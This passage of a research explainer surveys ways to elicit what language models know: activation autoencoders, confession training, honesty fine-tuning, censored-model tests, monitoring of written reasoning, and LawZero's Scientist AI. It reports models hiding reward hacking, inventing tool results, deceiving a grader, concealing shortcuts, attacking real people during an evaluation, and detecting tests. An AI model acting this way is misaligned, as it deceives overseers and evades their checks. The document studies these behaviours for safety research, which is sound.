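Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and recorded a vector at the line break, before the model began the second line. The verbaliser's description of the vector repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted phrases that weren't in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". The model then wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

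That match alone proves little, since anyone who needed a rhyme for "grab it" in a poem about a carrot might guess "rabbit". So the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors. If Δ is the edited vector minus the original one, the researchers changed the model's own vector h at the line break to

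h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole vector with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. A sceptic could also say that adding a mouse-like vector to any model makes it write about mice.

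Another experiment partly answers the sceptic's objection. When a user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one if its instructions contained a formula rewarding even numbers. The researchers took the text description of an activation vector from the end of those instructions and changed "reward" to "penalty". The resulting activation change made odd answers more common than a random change did, though the edit altered only what the model would be rewarded for. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

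### From research to monitoring

The same researchers had AI agents investigate a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models and conceal that it does so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because its training data included a fictional study listing chocolate among reward models' preferences. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder identified the underlying motive 12 to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools less than 3%.

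The autoencoder started as a copy of the model organism, so some of its descriptions may have come from information about the fictional study already stored in its weights. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

Anthropic has used autoencoders in safety checks before releasing models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, built from components people can interpret, but now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems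 without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read only the text may miss more. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes an impractical amount of compute. But developers may not need to train a new autoencoder after every model update, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of its model, with little loss in score.

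### Is the translator reading or guessing?

A translator is another trained model reporting on what a model knows, so it has the same problem: it may give the description readers expect, or infer something plausible from the context. Natural language autoencoders are initially trained on such guesses. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on these descriptions alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

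The rebuilding score rewards descriptions that fit the activations, even if they explain nothing. For example, a verbaliser could score well by copying out the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the rebuilt vector comes from a model that has just read a description, so it reflects a different state from the one researchers want to understand.

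Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several checks to detect invention and hidden codes.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare claims with the original text | Many were false, and further training did not reduce the rate. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. |
| See whether a claim recurs at neighbouring tokens | Recurring claims were more often true. |
| Delete one claim and rebuild the vector | Deleting true claims did more harm on average, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims. |
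| Paraphrase the description, reorder it or translate it into French | The score fell only slightly, so there was little sign of a hidden code. |
| Make a safety test more realistic | Descriptions mentioned being tested less often or equally often, though some differences could be chance. |

The first three checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning matter more here but are harder to check, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false.

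In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers: the age group of a blogger, the period of a piece of prose, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal knowledge a model doesn't give when asked. But people already knew the answers, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

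They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without an invented result suggested this. The results varied too much between training runs to show which kind of autoencoder did best.

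Descriptions seem less useful for explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a mistake, and none of their improvements to the autoencoder clearly helped. They cite a later study by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

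One way to reduce invented claims is to have another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. Doing it only for a final 50 steps made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail. The judging model could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, and it ignored claims about the model's inner state, so this training did not directly discourage the verbaliser from inventing beliefs.

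A higher rebuilding score doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions either. On tests about historical periods and mathematical reasoning, performance improved early in training and then declined while the score kept rising.

### Concepts without a short description

These tests all concern things people can easily put into words. A superhuman model may use concepts that people don't have, which is the ontology mismatch described earlier. Suppose the attack on the SmartVault's camera depends on a concept that would take a textbook to explain. The verbaliser has fewer than 500 tokens, so it may leave the concept out or name a familiar one that resembles it. The familiar name might bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original but mislead the reader.

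The verbaliser could also develop a code that only the reconstructor understands, since a code can score as well as a clear explanation. In some early experiments that skipped the training on Claude's descriptions, the text became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point, but they think enough training would probably still produce a hidden code.

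Paraphrasing exposes a code that depends on exact wording, but it could miss ordinary words used consistently with the wrong meaning. If the verbaliser wrote "the diamond is there" whenever the pressure plate registered the right weight, the reconstructor could learn to read the phrase that way, and translating it into French would not change that. This is less likely because the reconstructor starts out reading English normally, but the score doesn't penalise this misuse.

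A model may be unable to put some of its knowledge into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other tools could detect it in the activations.

Overseers can still use the score as a sign that a description is incomplete. They could reject any plan for which the predictor's activations are unusually hard to rebuild, even if they can't tell what is missing. But current autoencoders leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text, so a small but important omission would not stand out. A consistent mistranslation might not lower the score at all.

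## Training models to admit what they know

Researchers use probes and autoencoders to look for a model's beliefs without relying on its answers. A much simpler proposal is to ask the model and train it to answer candidly. Some of what models conceal is ordinary. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results it knew the user couldn't verify, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done.

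### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI introduced *confessions* in December 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about whether that answer followed the instructions. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an outside report on the research, a reward model then reads the request, the answer and the confession, and scores the confession for accuracy and completeness.

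The score for the confession doesn't affect the score for the main answer. To see why, suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it writes one that just prints the expected results. The program passes and earns 10 points. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the model says afterwards | One combined score | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the shortcut | 0 | 10 for the program, 1 for the confession |
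| Denies the shortcut | 10 | 10 for the program, 0 for the confession |

With a combined score, the model loses everything it gained if it admits the shortcut, so training teaches it to deny taking the shortcut. Separate scores let it keep the 10 points either way and earn one more by admitting the shortcut, provided the reward model can recognise a false denial. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* argues that a model that has cut corners therefore still has an incentive to say so. The drawback is that the confession reward only helps people find out about the shortcut and does nothing to discourage it.

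OpenAI used 12 evaluations to test a version of GPT-5 trained this way. The evaluations covered following instructions, resisting jailbreaks and answering accurately. Five measured hallucination, in which a model makes something up, and one required a script that ran in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

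| Outcome in the five hallucination tests | Share |
|---|---|
| No hallucination, no confession | 42.2% |
| Hallucination, which the model admitted | 39.2% |
| Everything else | 18.6% |

The last row must combine hallucinations the model didn't admit with confessions to hallucinations that never happened. Even if every case in that row were a hallucination the model didn't admit, it would have admitted about two thirds of all its hallucinations.

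OpenAI says that confessions usually fail because the model is confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. Such a confession would be honest but untrue. This explanation may well be right, but it is less certain than the rates, because telling confusion from concealment requires independent evidence of what the model believed.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows up with a closer look at the effects of training and a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's most interesting experiment for this question used a judge that the model could fool. The model had to write answers with an exact number of words. At first the judge caught about half of the answers with the wrong length, and it caught fewer as the model learned to exploit it. Yet the model's confessions improved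 until it admitted essentially every wrong length.

So a model can learn to deceive in its answers and admit it afterwards, in the same training run. But the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so it is hard to tell how much that training contributed. Other researchers suspected that a model would have admitted the deception anyway if asked clearly.

### From small errors to hidden aims

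Confession training would be more useful if honesty about things people can check carried over to things they can't. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a limited version of this with *self-report fine-tuning*. In training, the model gives a wrong answer to a factual question and then, in reply to a follow-up, admits that it was wrong. In the tests, the model receives a malicious secret objective alongside a user's ordinary task and has to pursue it without being caught. An interrogator then asks what it was doing. Models trained only to admit factual errors became more likely to reveal the secret objective.

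Oddly, this works even though the original model already admitted such factual errors every time. Training on the admissions alone had almost no effect. The model also had to learn to give the wrong answers it then admitted to, and later work found that the training carried over better when the model would never have given those answers by itself. If the model were simply practising honesty, neither detail should matter much.

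In November 2025, Anthropic compared many techniques for making models honest and detecting their lies, using five settings where models say things they believe to be false. One kind of training data showed honest replies to instructions that encouraged deception, and another showed a model admitting that it had deceived someone earlier in the conversation. The researchers also tried altering activations to make models more honest. According to a summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Asking the same model separately whether its statement was true worked well for detecting lies, with ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.88.

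It is hard to improve on simply asking a model. Anthropic's research on trained lie detectors, described earlier, found that the detectors barely outperformed models that had only been prompted when the kind of lie was unfamiliar. The comparison also suggests that consistent strategic deception doesn't arise easily, since models trained to lie could still recognise their own lies. But as Cooney and colleagues warned, many models trained to say false things may not believe the opposite. If so, a model that corrects a false statement isn't admitting that it lied.

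### What censored models know

Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models that were already dishonest, rather than making models dishonest for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often make false claims about these subjects or refuse to discuss them.

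To build a test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 such subjects, 960 in all. They asked Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini, which discusses these subjects freely, answered each question 20 times. They added a fact to the answer key only if it appeared in at least three of those answers and another model confirmed it. The key contained over 1,500 facts.

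Qwen sometimes answered these questions correctly, which is the first sign that it knew more than it usually said. The researchers found stronger evidence by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on honesty data unrelated to the censored subjects. Across ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned model revealed 73%. The new training data didn't contain those facts, so the model must have known them already. It also hadn't simply copied a Western model, because honesty data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

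However, fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, though by a smaller amount. The extra training may have worked partly by weakening the censorship instead of teaching honesty. Casademunt and colleagues think several of their most successful methods worked this way, by making it harder for the model to hide things. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

They also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own falsehoods. The results depended on how they asked.

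| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer as if another model had written it | Nearly as accurate as uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | Nearly as accurate as uncensored GPT-4.1 mini |
| Ask the model whether its last answer contained inaccuracies | Worked, with more false alarms | More confessions after true answers than after false ones |
| Probe trained on unrelated true and false instructions | Less accurate than judging | About as accurate as judging |

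The smaller model's confessions were worse than useless, yet it could identify the false answers when it thought they came from another model, so ignorance doesn't explain its failure to confess. The censorship may have mainly changed what the model would say when speaking for itself. An overseer can learn more by asking the same question in several ways.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a good lie detector could eventually remove the need for correct answers in honesty training. A model could judge its own statements, and developers could train it to avoid those it judged false. But the hidden facts in this test were common knowledge outside China, so a censored model could have judged the answers by predicting what an uncensored reader would call false, without consulting its own beliefs. The experiment shows that models can hold back what they know and that fairly simple training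 can recover much of it, but it doesn't distinguish a model's beliefs from those of well-informed people.

### Treating written reasoning as a report of belief

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it without asking for a confession. It can be revealing if developers have never rewarded the model for how the reasoning looks.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A passage from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts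 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Google doesn't deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, but there are other reasons to expect it to become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

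Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much models could do without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this without instructions. Developers may not notice the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but the test that measures this didn't exist when Google released the model.

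A model may not state what it believes even when it writes out its reasoning in full. During one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

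The model might have believed one thing while it worked and another when questioned. A simpler explanation is that its reasoning was an excuse and its answer to the direct question was closer to what it knew. The result is encouraging for asking models directly, though the model gave its answer in a separate conversation and that answer did not stop the attack.

### When the model suspects a test

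Most evidence that models confess comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an evaluation in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be taking an alignment test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affected behavior. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to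 36% for three earlier models.

cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. For confessions this is a serious gap. If a model confesses because it thinks the situation is a test, a high rate of confession in testing says little about its candour at work. Asking for confessions throughout training, as OpenAI did, makes the request itself less of a clue, but the task may still look artificial.

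### When nobody can check the confession

The person grading a confession may know less than the model, in which case the model is rewarded for a confession the grader believes. A confession that nobody argues against resembles the one-sided argument in the formula at the start, where honesty earns more reward than lying only if the judge is more likely to believe the truth than the falsehood.

Here is an invented example with two kinds of misconduct.

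| What the model did | Grader believes an admission | Grader believes a denial | Better-paid confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a program that prints the expected test results | 95% | 80% | Admission |
| Fooled the vault's camera using an unknown fact about transistors | 30% | 90% | Denial |

The grader misses four out of five denials about the program, but the model still does better by being honest, because an admission directs the grader to the relevant line. This advantage over ordinary answers explains how confessions could work without correct labels, as OpenAI reports they do. In the SmartVault, however, the grader can't follow the explanation, so a truthful confession looks like a mistake, and training would teach the model which confessions people find believable.

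A human simulator would have the same problem without trying to conceal anything. If asked whether its answer was honest, it would predict the overseer's conclusion, which is "yes". Completeness is even harder to grade than accuracy. As Anthropic notes about lie detectors, a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false, and a grader can only mark an omission if there is some sign of what is missing.

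Supporters of confessions can reply that honesty may be the easier habit to learn. Developers could ask for confessions only on tasks where a grader can confirm an admission. On those tasks, a model would earn full marks by following either the rule "say what happened" or the rule "say what happened unless nobody can check". The second rule is more complex because the model must also work out what each grader can check. If training favours simple rules, it should favour the first, and the model would then also confess to the hidden theft.

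The reply depends on how much extra work the dishonest rule takes, and a model that has learned to predict people may easily tell what they can check. The reply also depends on keeping misleading cases out of training, since each one rewards a believable denial over a true confession. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes implies that a sufficiently capable model would learn to recognize these cases too.

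The experiments give the reply some support. Models trained to admit factual errors also revealed secret objectives, and training on unrelated honesty data led a model to state facts that developers had trained it to suppress. In the word-count task, confessions became more honest while the answers became more deceptive. These results would be surprising if models tended to learn narrow rules about who can check what.

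However, the gains were incomplete, and ordinary chat data produced some of them too. More importantly, the researchers could check every confession they counted, so a model that had learned to be candid only about things people can verify would have done just as well. The most natural next test would use questions that nobody can answer when the model confesses but whose answers become known later. Developers would need to keep those answers out of the training.

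## A predictor that separates what is said from what is true

A grader who can't check whether a confession is true ends up rewarding whichever confession sounds believable. Scientist AI is a proposed system whose central part, the Predictor, would never learn from anyone's approval. It would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true, using data that separates what people have said from what someone has measured or proved. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed Scientist AI with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build it.

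The Predictor takes a statement and outputs a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The Predictor doesn't hold conversations or have a user to please.

### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models start by learning to predict text, so if many people repeat a false claim, the model learns to repeat it too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the text into true statements before training. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems go in as plain facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said it, with the date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the society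 made this claim in 2025.

The claim becomes a *hidden variable*, which is either true or false but which nobody has observed directly. Whenever the data record that someone wrote X, the system has to consider "X is true" as one possible reason, along with others such as a wish to sell something. People can then ask separately whether this person would write X and whether X is true.

Separating what is said from what is true would remove the advantage that labelling mistakes give the human simulator. If a fake diamond fools the person labelling a SmartVault film, the data show only that the labeller wrote "yes, still there", which is true whether or not the diamond is there.

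### Does vitamin C prevent colds?

Many people believe that taking vitamin C prevents colds, though for most people it doesn't. Suppose the Predictor starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true, then finds it on a website. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The new odds are

old odds × P(site writes it if true) / P(site writes it if false).

| Who runs the site | Would write it if true | Would write it if false | Overall chance of writing it | Chance the claim is true, once the site has written it |
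|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful medical reviewer | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| A shop selling vitamin C | 95% | 90% | 91% | 21% |

The shop would almost certainly make the claim either way, so reading it barely changes the probability that it is true. Adding trial results to the data that are 20 times as likely if vitamin C doesn't work as if it does lowers the chance that the claim is true from 21% to about 1%, but the chance that another such shop would make it stays at about 90%.

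The Predictor has to infer each source's bias from evidence such as how often the shop's claims have agreed with measurements.

### Theories, averages and computing power

The Predictor's target depends on a *prior*, a starting probability for every theory of how the world works. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours short theories. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, a theory that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less likely. The data then make theories more likely if they predicted what people observed, and less likely if they didn't. The probability of X is an average over all the theories:

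P(X | data) = sum over theories T of P(T | data) × P(X | T, data).

If the Predictor is 80% sure that the vitamin C website belongs to a shop and 20% sure that it belongs to a careful reviewer, the average is 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 67%, or about 30%. Averaging also accounts for unlikely dangers. Suppose theories with 90% of the probability imply that a plan is harmless, and the rest imply a disaster. Using only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero, while averaging puts it at 10%.

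Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to favour truth over imitation. A single fact about a chemical can explain what many people write about it in different places. A theory without that fact has to explain each statement separately.

No computer could add up all these theories, so a neural network, the Predictor, estimates the result. It can give a quick answer, or a second model, the Explainer, can first suggest a few hidden statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest the outline of a proof. More computing power should bring the estimate closer to the exact average, but it doesn't add evidence, so if the data leave a question at 50%, even a perfect calculation would give 50%.

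### A forecaster with no stake in the result

A forecaster who can influence events can cheat by making its own predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil. To avoid giving the Predictor this incentive, the developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. It could still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asked.

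Training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar error scores, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and nobody can calculate C or R directly, so the argument rests on the reasons for thinking them small.

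The main reason is that serious harm would usually take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a Predictor has to approve a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals for each. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a bad assumption for honesty, because a Predictor that reports what people would conclude makes a mistake every time people are fooled. That single tendency could produce all 10,000 mistakes without any plan to harm anyone.

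### What researchers have tested

Bengio and colleagues specify what a program that sorts text into facts and claims must do, but don't provide one. None of the work on LawZero's research page reports results from a trained Predictor. One experiment there tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by disturbing their activations at one sentence and asking them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes disturb activations in a similar way during training, so a model might be able to tell training from normal use.

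LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' harmful actions.

Meanwhile, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether existing models already have one property that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. Their direct answers should match the answers they get by averaging over a hidden variable. In one task, a model reads several sources' reports about a claim, along with each source's track record. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely the claim is, how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is in each case. If the model gives 80% for "careful", 90% for the claim if the source is careful and 40% if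 it is careless, its direct answer should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

An answer of 70% would be inconsistent. Potash measured these gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap between the two answers | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
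| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two best models were consistent to within two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly came from random variation between wordings of the same question, so averaging several answers would reduce them. More of Gemini's inconsistency persisted when the wording changed.

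Within every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so a large gap is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. But a small gap is only weak evidence of a small error, since GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap. Potash's prompts also explained what the hidden variable was, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained as LawZero proposes would learn the intended meaning by itself.

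### The cost of approximation

An average over a few explanations can leave out the one that matters. If the Explainer never generates the explanation that someone has hacked the SmartVault's camera using an unknown fact about transistors, the Predictor's average will omit that possibility, however many familiar explanations it includes.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. They argue that confident mistakes should become rare as training continues. For example, the Predictor should seldom give a statement a probability above 95% when the exact average is below 90%. However, their proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the exact average on almost all the questions people ask, and a sceptic would mainly doubt that assumption.

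Until then, Bengio and colleagues suggest safety margins. If the Predictor's estimates are usually within three percentage points of the exact average and the highest acceptable risk is 10%, people could approve only actions with an estimated risk below 7%. Choosing the margin requires knowing how large the errors are, and they leave that measurement to future work. More computing power should reduce the errors on any fixed set of questions. But people will also ask more capable systems harder questions, so it isn't clear that the errors will shrink as systems improve.

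### Is a predictor useful enough?

Many people want AI to do things for them, so they may choose a system that acts over one that only gives probabilities. Bengio and colleagues would put the Predictor inside ordinary software that searches databases, runs tools and follows goals that people can read and check. The Predictor could also screen its own answers or the actions of an untrusted agent. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the figure.

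The software could also ask the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then take those actions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, Bengio (2025) accepted that this would bring back the usual problems with agents' goals.

LawZero doesn't plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, so the Predictor has to match those models' abilities by training on converted text. Bengio and colleagues argue that the conversion loses no information, but they haven't tested whether current training methods would make the Predictor as capable. As agents improve, people give up more by not using them, though a reliable guardrail also becomes more valuable.

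### What "true" would come to mean

The most fundamental objection is that the data may not determine whether "X is true" means that X is true or that well-informed experts would accept X. People write what they believe, so expert opinion explains their writing at least as directly as the facts do. Expert opinion is also fairly coherent, so consistency methods have trouble separating it from truth. In the vitamin C example, both meanings would lead to a low probability.

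Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has to use words consistently across translations, paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. A wrong meaning should fit this evidence less well and take longer to describe. If the meaning remains unclear, they want the Predictor to express uncertainty.

Measurements help separate the truth from what experts believed at the time. For example, many geologists once rejected the idea that continents move, and later measurements showed that they do. But data containing both the rejection and the measurements wouldn't separate the truth from what experts would conclude after seeing all the measurements. In the hidden theft, the available measurement is the hacked film. If the developers record it as "a diamond was on the pedestal", the data will contain a falsehood. If they record it as "the camera produced this picture", the record is true, but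 it fits both meanings of "the diamond is there".

Asked at the talk which part might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that hidden variables drift from their intended meaning, and said it was impossible to rule out completely. He suggested testing whether the Predictor uses words the way an ordinary language model does. The test could catch large changes in meaning, but ordinary models learned what words mean from people, so it is a poor test of whether "true" means more than what people would accept.

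Bengio also acknowledged that the proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system might know things it doesn't report. The hope is that it would still be right whenever it was confident, so a guardrail could treat "unknown" as unsafe. This is an advantage if "true" has the right meaning. If the word has come to mean what experts would accept, the Predictor could assign a 98% chance that the stolen diamond is still on its pedestal, and nothing in its training data would contradict that estimate.

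Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Bengio and colleagues don't address the theorem, but the prior might offer a way around it, since a preference for short theories could give developers a reason to expect an honest Predictor. The theory has to include the facts to explain the measurements, and adding a model of expert opinion would make the theory longer. But the Predictor needs that model too, because most of its data record what people wrote. Once the theory includes both, interpreting "X is true" as a claim about expert opinion may take no more description than interpreting it as a claim about the facts.

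This problem is likely to grow as the Predictor becomes more capable. A better Predictor would model experts more accurately and would also work out more facts that no expert could confirm. The two meanings would then give different answers to more questions, and people would have few measurements of their own to show which meaning the Predictor had learned.
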